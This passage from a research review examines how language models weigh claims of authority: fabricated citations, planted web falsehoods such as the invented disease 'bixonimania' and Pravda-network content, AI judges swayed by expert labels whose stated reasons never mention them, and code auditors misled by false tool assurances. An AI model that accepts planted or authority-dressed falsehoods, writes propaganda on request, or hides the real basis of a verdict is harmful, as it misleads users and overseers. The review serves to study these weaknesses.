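| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 |

Khurana and colleagues interpret this as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. But a model that deferred to citations would accept a true claim more readily when a citation supported it. Three models, Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, also made fewer errors on false claims that came with a fabricated citation, so the citation seems to have made them more likely to reject any claim, true or false.

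For Claude Haiku, the published figures allow a rough calculation of discrimination and threshold, if an error on a true claim means rejecting it and an error on a false claim means accepting it:

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No citation | Fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (H) | 68% | 53% |
| False claims accepted (F) | 17% | 10% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.25 | 0.59 |

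Claude's change was mostly in its threshold. It became much stricter but only slightly worse at discrimination, meaning telling true claims from false ones. By the same calculation, Llama's discrimination fell more, from just over 1 to about 0.8. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both true and false claims, which is a clear loss of discrimination.

Suspicion may even have been reasonable, because half the citations came from the wrong field. A claim about a film, for example, might cite a medical journal. On legal claims, DeepSeek's error rate was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. Errors on true claims with fabricated citations were most common in general knowledge, at 78% for Llama and 77% for Claude. In that category, even the "real" citations referred to papers on other subjects, because the claims came from Wikipedia, which supplied no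 suitable citations. A reader who notices that a reference doesn't fit has grounds to doubt the reference, but should still not deny a fact they know to be true.

In Khurana and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek were wrong more often on false claims with no citation than on true claims with a fabricated citation. Gemma's error rates were 42% and 24%, and the gap was smaller for DeepSeek. This contradicts their statement that a true claim with a fabricated citation was the worst condition for every model.

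The prestige of the journal made almost no difference. Error rates varied by less than four points across four tiers of venue, and no model's error rate rose or fell steadily with prestige. The form of the citation mattered more. Openings such as "According to [source]" tended to cause the most errors, while a bare surname and year caused the fewest in six of the seven models.

### Discharge notes and Reddit posts

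In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues found that language models repeated false medical advice far more often from hospital notes than from social media. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted fabricated information almost 47% of the time when it appeared in a hospital discharge note and 9% of the time when it appeared in a Reddit post, compared with about 32% overall.

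These figures do not isolate the effect of format, because the false claims also differed. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers inserted one invented recommendation into each real discharge note but took common health myths from Reddit. One note recommended that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. A model's training data probably includes many refutations of popular myths but few, if any, of the cold-milk advice. To measure the effect of format, researchers would have to put that same advice in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

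The surrounding text also differed. An altered discharge note is a genuine medical document with one bad sentence, so most of what the model reads in it is credible. Because all the test material contained misinformation, the results show how readily the models accepted advice in each format, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

Reuters reports that models were also more likely to agree with false information when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed it. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers posed each prompt once in neutral words and ten times with a named logical fallacy.

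Reports of the study differ on its size. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reproduces a text from *The Lancet*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai gives nine leading models and more than a million. GPT-4o was the least susceptible to false claims, and the worst model accepted up to 63.6% of them. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, so hospitals that choose a model for its specialist vocabulary may get one that accepts more false claims.

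### Why the cues have different effects

Adding references to a web passage did not make it more convincing to language models in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Two years later, Kumar and Chopra found that a note with a single mention of a verified source changed most of Grok's answers. Newer models may respond differently, but the cues were also different. A reference in a passage only suggests that evidence exists, whereas Kumar and Chopra's note gave the answer and presented it as verified.

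By Wan and colleagues' standard, such a note is about as relevant to the question as a text can be, which may explain part of its effect. The claim to authority also has an effect of its own, because hedged notes that named the same answers changed fewer responses.

A newspaper's circulation affected answers while a journal's prestige did not, which is harder to explain. Schuster and colleagues gave the model circulation figures and put two rival sources side by side. In AuthorityBench, the model saw one citation at a time and had to infer the journal's prestige from its name. Perhaps models respond to status when the text states it and offers a comparison. An experiment could test this by putting two journals and their rankings in the same prompt.

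The size of a label's effect also depends on what the label is tested against. In some tests, the model sees two sources that disagree about an invented person, and the label shifts its preference between them. In others, a single source contradicts a known fact, so the label has to outweigh what the model learned in training. A 10-point preference in the first kind of test therefore can't be compared directly with an 80% flip rate in the second.

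Larger models are not necessarily more resistant, and Khurana and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently more robust. GPT-5.4 gave up nearly half its correct answers, while Gemini-3.1-Pro had a low flip rate. These two and Grok-4.20 are the most advanced models in any of these experiments, none of which covers the newer models their makers have since released.

### When following the label makes sense

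It was reasonable for Schuster and colleagues' models to favour the civil registry, because registries record dates of birth, anonymous accounts usually don't, and the input contained no other evidence. But no ranking of sources is right for every subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, a case where ranking newspapers above individuals would have favoured the wrong source.

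Even giving up a correct answer can follow from a sensible policy. Suppose that a model is right 92% of the time by itself, like GPT-5.4 on the trivia questions, and that a source is right with probability s. If their errors are independent, then in the cases where exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the source is:

0.92 and s enter as s × 0.08 / (s × 0.08 + 0.92 × (1 − s))

When a model that is right 92% of the time disagrees with a source that is right 99% of the time, the source is right in about 90% of cases, so the model should usually defer to it. Always deferring would raise the model's accuracy to 99%. It would also give the model a flip rate of 100% in Kumar and Chopra's test, which is limited by design to cases where deferring is a mistake.

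If the source is right only 60% of the time, the chance drops to about 12%, and the model should keep its own answer. Whether the model should defer therefore depends on how accurate sources with that label are. Anyone can type "verified", and a model that sees only text can't confirm it. The label deserves more weight if a trusted part of the system attached it after checking where the document came from, and very little if it appears in the document itself.

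How much a model defers to a document should also depend on what the model already knows. A model that is right 92% of the time on average may be nearly certain about the capital of France but guessing about a minor football final. A good reader would defer to the document more readily about the football final, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that models do this to some extent.

Kumar and Chopra propose a way to tell reasonable deference from gullibility: keep a document's claim the same while varying its source, and separately vary whether the claim is correct. Researchers could then compare how often a correct document leads a model to fix a mistake with how often a wrong one leads it to abandon a right answer. A model that does both equally often is following documents whether or not they are correct. Gemini's flip rate of 0.6% would be impressive if it also accepted corrections,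 but a model that ignored every document would score just as well.

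## What do chatbots do with official-looking falsehoods on the open web?

In the experiments on source preference, researchers chose the documents a model saw, but a chatbot with web access finds its own. Some of these contain falsehoods deliberately made to look like science or news. One researcher planted such a falsehood to see what would happen.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024 she and her team made up "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she also invented a researcher and a university, because she expected AI systems to rank academic sources highly.

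Starting in mid-March, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and then two preprints on Preprints.org. The first preprint, about detecting the disease with machine learning, appeared on 26 April. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a trial in which four weeks of blue light increased pigmentation around the eyes by 15%, compared with less than 2% in a control group.

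Anyone who read the second preprint closely could see that it was a joke. The lead author's full name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser". The methods section mentions "very made-up participants", and the funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*. Other signs take some knowledge to spot. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and some participants have skin types Q to Z on a scale that has only six types, numbered I to VI.

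The most obvious jokes are in the methods section and at the end. The title includes the phrase "r-BS design", but the abstract reads like a normal one apart from the wavelengths and the skin types. A person or program that read only the abstract would not see the words "made-up".

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, quotes what chatbots wrote in April 2024 about bixonimania, the invented disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some questions to the chatbots named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

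When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids without naming a condition, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

The disease also got into *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at an Indian teaching hospital. Patients with more screen time had darker circles, and in discussing this the researchers presented bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. They cited one of the preprints, which they had probably not read closely. A reader who left the chatbot to check the disease could now find real doctors writing about it, and Osmanovic Thunström believes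 that the article also made the disease look more credible to the chatbots.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* published its report on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues was also gone after almost two years online, and a notice cited "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots then began describing the disease as fake. By then, a search for the name led to *Nature*'s report and a Wikipedia article, so the change does not show that the chatbots had become better at judging sources.

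### What the case leaves open

The case shows that a few pages about an invented disease can be enough for large companies' chatbots to present it as real. We can't tell from it how often this happens, or why, since there was no control.

Osmanovic Thunström had expected academic trappings to matter, but the dates raise some doubt. Unless all three chatbots gave their April answers in the last five days of the month, at least one had only blog posts to draw on. The team could have used a second invented disease, described only in blogs, as a control. They would also have needed a real disease with equally little written about it, to see whether the chatbots treated it differently.

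She attributes the problem mainly to training, particularly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that developers use to build language models. She also mentions that chatbots now read the web live. The April answers more likely came from live search, because the oldest blog post was at most about six weeks old at the time, and developers usually need months to train a model on newly collected text and release it. Later answers could have come from either source. Asking the same models the same questions with web search turned off would have shown whether the answers came from training or live search.

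### NewsGuard's audits

Audits test many chatbots with many questions, so they can measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods. The most widely cited audits come from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites and licenses its data to technology companies. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a network of 167 websites that imitate local newspapers. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, created the stories.

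Some of the sites used the names of defunct newspapers, such as *The Houston Post*. One chatbot called an article from the imitation *Post* a "credible news report", and another said ChicagoChron.com had "a reputation for accuracy". These chatbots apparently treated a familiar-sounding name as evidence of where an article came from, much as Stanford students did with a logo.

NewsGuard wrote three prompts for each story. One asked neutrally whether it was true, one assumed that it was, and one asked the chatbot to produce disinformation. The ten chatbots gave 570 answers:

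| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false story as fact | 152 | 27% |
| Repeated it with a disclaimer | 29 | 5% |
| Debunked it | 245 | 43% |
| Did not answer | 144 | 25% |

The published rate of 32% combines the top two rows. It also combines answers that repeat a falsehood in response to a neutral question with propaganda written on request, which does not necessarily mean the chatbot failed to identify the story as false. For example, when NewsGuard asked for a news item about a Ukrainian "troll factory", eight of the ten chatbots wrote it. At that rate, similar requests for all 19 stories would have produced 152 false answers, as many as the whole top row. The actual rate must have been lower, since neutral questions produced false answers too, but the 32% clearly overstates how often a curious user would have been misled.

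NewsGuard defends such prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test them, but not to combine the results with those from neutral questions in a single figure.

In NewsGuard's general audit, which covers false claims from the news of the month, chatbots repeated falsehoods 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. These figures are not comparable with the 32% from the June 2024 audit of Dougan's network, which tested different claims. The rise does not necessarily mean that chatbots got worse at recognising falsehoods, because the rate also depends on how often they decline to answer. If the chatbots in the June 2024 audit had answered the 144 questions they left unanswered, and had got them right and wrong in the same proportions as the rest, the share of false answers would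 have risen from 32% to 42%, and the share of debunkings from 43% to 58%.

NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, so it has a commercial interest in results that show chatbots can't judge those sites. Sadeghi discloses that Microsoft licenses NewsGuard's data for Copilot, one of the chatbots tested. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but the 2024 audit is harder to check because it gives only combined totals for all ten chatbots. NewsGuard also asks only about false claims, so its rates measure how often chatbots accept falsehoods but not how well they distinguish them from true claims.

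### Chatbots against search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, so it matters which does better on the same questions. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a comparison it had made with NewsGuard, titled *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had pushed since December 2025, along with its fact-checks. The researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each story, and none that requested propaganda.

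In a mid-July test, six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex) were asked 30 questions. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers met this standard. All six chatbots pointed out the error when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

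NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often, even though the test was lenient on search engines. A page with one sound link passed, even if a reader would have clicked on another. But Yandex is Russian, and if its results were unusually bad, they may have worsened the search engines' average.

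The summaries that search engines print above their links did worse than both. They debunked most of the stories overall, but left stories unchallenged more often than the links below them did. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, while Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers counted as failures still contained useful context and links.

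Some answers were partly right. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI also said that it could find no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

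NPR's three-quarters figure can't be compared with NewsGuard's earlier rates to show that chatbots have improved. NPR's test didn't include requests for propaganda. Some of its stories were also seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to write about them, whereas NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread.

### When there is little else to find

The timing of a web search matters because a chatbot can only use the pages that exist at that point. A data void is a query for which few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones dominate the results. "Bixonimania" was a clear example, since nobody else had ever used the word. A chatbot may therefore repeat a page's false claims either because it treats the page as reliable or because it finds nothing else.

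Researchers' debate about this has focused mostly on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It saw this as a sign of "LLM grooming", flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models pick them up in training or through search.

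Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested that explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, on topics such as biological laboratories in Armenia. If grooming had worked broadly, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all three kinds of question.

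Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were about the obscure stories, and none were about the well-known falsehoods. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda links for one of NewsGuard's questions, whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In an informal test described on the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called that story false and linked to fact-checks.

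The pattern fits the idea of data voids, but the evidence is thin. The chatbots mostly gave the same answer each time, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 separate questions would. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Unlike the other questions, one that closely follows a Pravda story has both few good pages covering it and a Pravda page that matches its wording very well. Wan and colleagues found that most of their models favoured text that closely matched the question, so a good match might have brought up Pravda even if better pages had existed.

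Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Going by the study's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21, though it hardly ever cited the network. Those answers may have drawn on other pages, on training or on the wording of the question, and Alyukov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that the model made them up.

Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this, and Lawfare, an American site on national security, describes how Russian campaigns repeat the same terms across fringe websites until AI systems pick them up. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network works this way, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.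 Their objection is about the network's intentions, though, and a chatbot could treat a Pravda page as reliable whatever those intentions were.

To find out whether a chatbot trusts a false page or merely lacks an alternative, researchers would have to control what its search returns. The two explanations predict different results:

| Pages the search returns | If the chatbot trusts official-looking pages | If it repeats whatever it finds |
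|---|---|---|
| An anonymous page with a false claim | Usually doubts the claim | Repeats the claim |
| An official-looking page with the same claim | Repeats the claim | Repeats the claim |
| The official-looking page and a plain page with a sound correction | Usually sides with the false claim | May report either page, or both |

Once the preprints were out, bixonimania belonged in the middle row, where both explanations predict the same result. *Nature*'s report later supplied a correction, but *Nature* also looks authoritative, so a chatbot that goes by appearances would have changed its answer too. NPR's finding that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones is just as ambiguous. Claude may have trusted those sites or found little else on those questions.

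An ordinary audit could rule out a void in some cases by recording every page that the chatbot's search returned. If the chatbot repeated the falsehood even though one of those pages was sound, a void can't be the explanation. NPR's comparison suggests that chatbots can also resist a falsehood when there is a void. They failed less often than search engines on the same questions, so they must sometimes have challenged a story for which a search engine's first page offered only false links. They may have searched more widely. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

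Even in a true void, a chatbot can avoid repeating what it finds. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claim, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation outlets, while the others treated Pravda as one side among conflicting reports. Only one of the 30 identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation. ChatGPT did better in NPR's test when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited petition data.

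## Are AI systems that grade or audit work swayed by claims of authority?

A model judge usually receives a question and two answers and chooses between them. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Justice or Prejudice?* that scoring answers singly is less reliable, because context easily sways a judge that has no reference answer to compare with. Claims of authority could still sway a judge that compares two answers, as a "verified source" swayed the question-answering models.

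A judge's mistakes spread further than a chatbot's. Developers use judges to build benchmarks, select training data and compare models, as Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *BiasScope*. If a judge overrates answers with references and its verdicts are used in training, the next model would tend to learn to add references, real or not.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that ranks models by having a GPT-4 judge compare each model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed rival. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the 1,000 verdicts determine the model's score. In one case, a further round of training on preferences between answers raised a small model's score from 18.0 to 40.8. On tests with known answers, the same training raised the model's safety score by 5 points but lowered its world knowledge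 score by 1.8, so its rise in the ranking was little evidence that its answers were true.

### Invented references and a sarcastic tone

Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues as showing that fabricated citations can make judges less accurate. Ye's group included authority in its own tests for 12 kinds of bias. In the authority test, a language model adds an invented book reference to one of two answers, and the judge compares the pair again. In one example, the reference supports the claim that 3.11 is larger than 3.8. Ye's group counts a judge as robust if its verdict stays the same. This measures influence but not accuracy, since a judge that always chose the first answer would pass.

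References are only one feature that might sway a judge. Feuer and colleagues changed the answers of a high-scoring model in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to the answers | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Duller, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one fact. The judge may also have missed many of the errors because it had no answer key. Still, few people who wanted correct answers would rank these faults as the judge did.

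If length and tone affect scores this much, adding a reference could raise a score just by making the answer look more complete, even if the judge gives no weight to the authority cited. To isolate the effect of authority, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only what they tell the judge about its author.

### Swapping the labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this in *The Silent Judge*. They asked GPT-4o to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions. They labelled the first answer in each pair as written by a human expert and the second as coming from an unknown source, then swapped the labels.

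| Label on first answer | Label on second answer | First answer chosen | Expert-labelled answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Unknown | 62% | 62% |
| Unknown | Expert | 44% | 56% |

The first answer's share differs by 18 points between the two rows, which is the shift the paper reports. Each answer carries the expert label once, so averaging the last column cancels out differences in quality and position. Answers with the expert label won 59% of the comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the label had no effect. The 18 points are a net figure, so GPT-4o changed at least 18 of its 100 verdicts but could have changed more, for example 30, with 24 in favour of the label and 6 against it.

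By the same measure, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred human authors to AI and AI to unknown sources, both for these answers and for short stories. Some gaps are tiny. On the Reddit answers, GPT-4o preferred humans to AI by 4 points. Even if that gap came from four changed verdicts that all went the same way, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The researchers tested the expert label only with GPT-4o and only on the Reddit answers.

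Neither judge mentioned a label in any of the reasons it gave. The reasons were about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and more labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Gender labels shifted the verdicts by at most 6 points and in no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The preference for human over AI authors barely exceeded this noise on the Reddit answers, where four of the judges shifted by 6 or 7 points. It was clearer on stories, where the six judges shifted by 7 to 45 points.

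The largest shift, 74 points for Alibaba's Qwen3, came from labelling one story's author as educated and the other's as uneducated, though that figure combines the benefit of one label with the penalty of the other. Education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's stated reasons on the Reddit answers but in only 13% on the stories. A developer who checked those reasons for bias would have missed most of it in the stories.

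Marioriyad and colleagues hold that a faithful judge should ignore who wrote an answer. This is debatable for factual questions, since deferring to a reliable source can be sensible. The rule makes more sense for a benchmark, where the developer can leave out who wrote each answer, though claims of authority inside an answer are harder to remove.

### When one of the answers is wrong

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether scholarly-sounding text leads AI judges to choose wrong answers. They used 500 questions that have known answers but invite popular misconceptions. For each question, they had a language model add invented studies and scholarly wording to a wrong answer and make the right one sound casual or unsure. They then tried two remedies. In the first, they warned the judge beforehand that citations and academic language do not make an answer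 correct. In the second, called self-correction, the judge reviewed its first verdict for bias and then decided again.

| Judge | Right with the usual instructions | Right after a warning | Right after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With the usual instructions, Gemma did about as well as guessing. Claude did best, but Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may do better. Lai and colleagues found fewer biases in larger judge models. Their software confirmed 48 biases in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 in one with 14 billion. But on a harder test they built with the same software, four of five leading models did no better than guessing.

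Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the same questions without citations, so the first column of the table mixes the effect of authority with ordinary mistakes. Another test in their paper, drawn from the same collection of questions, paired confident wrong answers with hesitant right ones, without citations. Claude was right 99% of the time, and the other two judges more than 92%. Ignorance and hesitant wording therefore probably explain few of the errors in the table, so the citations are the most likely cause.

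But some of those errors are debatable. One question asked what link Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* had confirmed. The "wrong" answer said that Wakefield had documented a link with vaccination, which is what the fraudulent paper claimed, while the "right" one said there was probably no such link. A judge could pick the first answer because it addresses the question more directly.

The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, and self-correction corrected 28. When self-correction failed, Claude typically recognised in its review that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but found no bias because its first verdict could have been based on relevance. Self-correction worked less well when Claude was asked about bias in general, with accuracy reaching only 80.8%.

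The invented citations were always attached to the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Part of the gain from the warning may therefore come from judges marking down any answer with a citation, which would make them less accurate when a correct answer cites a real study. Yin and colleagues did not test such answers.

### Auditors that rely on another program's report

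The judges in these experiments could not look up citations, but a model that audits computer code can often check what it is told against the code itself.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied models that look for security flaws using notes from a static-analysis tool, a program that inspects code without running it. The study used two versions of each function (a small unit of code), one from before a security fix and one from after. A typical flaw is a missing check, such as a check that a number is not too large for the memory set aside. Some of the notes were accurate. Others gave a false assurance that the missing check was there, or a false alarm that the check added by the fix was missing. Reading the function was enough to expose either falsehood.

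DeepSeek's model deepseek-chat gave the following shares of correct verdicts:

| | With accurate notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions (false assurance) | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired functions (false alarm) | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss real flaws, while false alarms made it more accurate, apparently because it looked for the check and found it. Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances lowered the share of real flaws found by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the seven. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any model in the study.

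Accuracy can hide the effect in a model that flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

shift from assurances = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | accurate notes)

shift from alarms = P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | accurate notes)

Averaged over the seven new models, the first shift was +11 points and the second was −6. The asymmetry (the first shift minus the second, calculated before rounding) was 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24. It would have been zero if the models had followed both kinds of note equally. This resembles the errors of omission people make when they rely on alarms.

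Liu and Gao report that earlier work by Shahriar and colleagues found that labels such as "marked SAFE" mainly change how readily a model flags code. The two findings are compatible because a claim about a particular line, unlike a bare label, gives the model something specific to check.

The models could have caught more of the false assurances. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of cases with a false alarm but in only 28% of those with a false assurance. Liu and Gao then asked it to check each claim separately. The table adds d′, counting the rejection of a false claim as a success and the rejection of a true one as an error:

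| When asked to check | Assurances | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 76% | 79% |
| True claims rejected | 2% | 45% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.8 | 0.9 |

When asked, the model was far better at telling true from false assurances than at telling true from false alarms, yet in its audits it mostly did not verify the assurances. It was sceptical of alarms, including nearly half of the true ones. These figures come from one model. The false assurances also cited specific lines that did not contain the check, so mistakes in a real tool's output may be harder to spot.

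### Rewording the notes or checking them separately

Liu and Gao tested four remedies on 83 functions, and the best was to reword each assurance as a claim still to be verified. With false assurances, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found from 64% to 82%. However, picking the best of four remedies on the same functions used to measure it tends to exaggerate the result. On 66 other functions, the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

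Printing the cited line of code next to each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. Removing all the assurances also did not help when they were false, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were accurate.

Checking the claims separately worked better. The model first compared every claim with the code, then audited the code with a list of the contradicted claims. On new functions with false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were accurate. In earlier trials, deleting the contradicted claims helped only about half as much as listing them.

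The same check raised the detection rate of Alibaba's qwen-plus by 6 points when it was given false assurances and lowered it by 5 points when it was given accurate notes, but either change could be due to chance. The check also doubles the number of calls to the model, a large increase for notes that added little to begin with. Giving deepseek-chat all the tool's accurate notes improved its accuracy by only 2 points over giving it none, which could also be due to chance.

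## Do models learn from training text which sources to believe?

A model answering a question no longer has access to its training documents, so it can't re-examine them the way a code auditor can compare a false assurance with the code. If the model is to give an official notice more weight than an imitation, that difference has to arise during training.

### Predicting a text without checking it

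Training adjusts a model so that the word fragments that actually come next in each document become more probable. It does this by lowering a sum known as the loss:

loss = −log P(1st fragment) − log P(2nd | 1st) − log P(3rd | 1st and 2nd) − …

Training makes a model more likely to predict whatever temperature a text gives for baking a cake, whether that is 350°F in a cookbook or 450°F in a hoax. The training loss has no term for whether anyone has checked the temperature. A letterhead or a warning adds a few tokens to predict, and otherwise matters only if it helps the model predict the rest of the text.

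Models can still learn to favor true claims, because mistakes are often inconsistent with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability the models gave the correct solution with the total probability they gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

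When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) gave the correct solution 59%. When all the errors followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, so it showed no preference for the truth. Three smaller models showed no preference in either case. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the correct solution reached 56% against a false rule of another kind. Still, training seems better at filtering out scattered errors than a falsehood that always takes the same form, which is the kind an organised campaign produces.

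### Labels with a track record

A label can come to influence a model if it helps the model predict other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, a two-stage experiment first released in 2023. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whose names they replaced with random strings.

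Suppose the random string "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Some training items paired a question about what xyz did with the answer "queen". Others were definitions that linked a string to a person, and each began with one of two tags. The tags were also random strings, so they had no meaning before training. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other never did.

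In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, without questions. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were right, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag.

The difference was small but statistically clear. It grew with the reliability of the tags and disappeared when they were right only half the time. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag more than correct ones with the other tag. When the researchers asked for people's names, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. The order reversed when they merged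 the two stages into one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried to tell from the model's internal numbers which tag had introduced a given string, but could not with the word order they normally used. So although the tag affected how much the model learned, it apparently left no record of the source that the model could use when answering.

Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a larger effect when two sources contradicted each other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, further training text without a source agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20:

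| Share of cases in which other text agreed with TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

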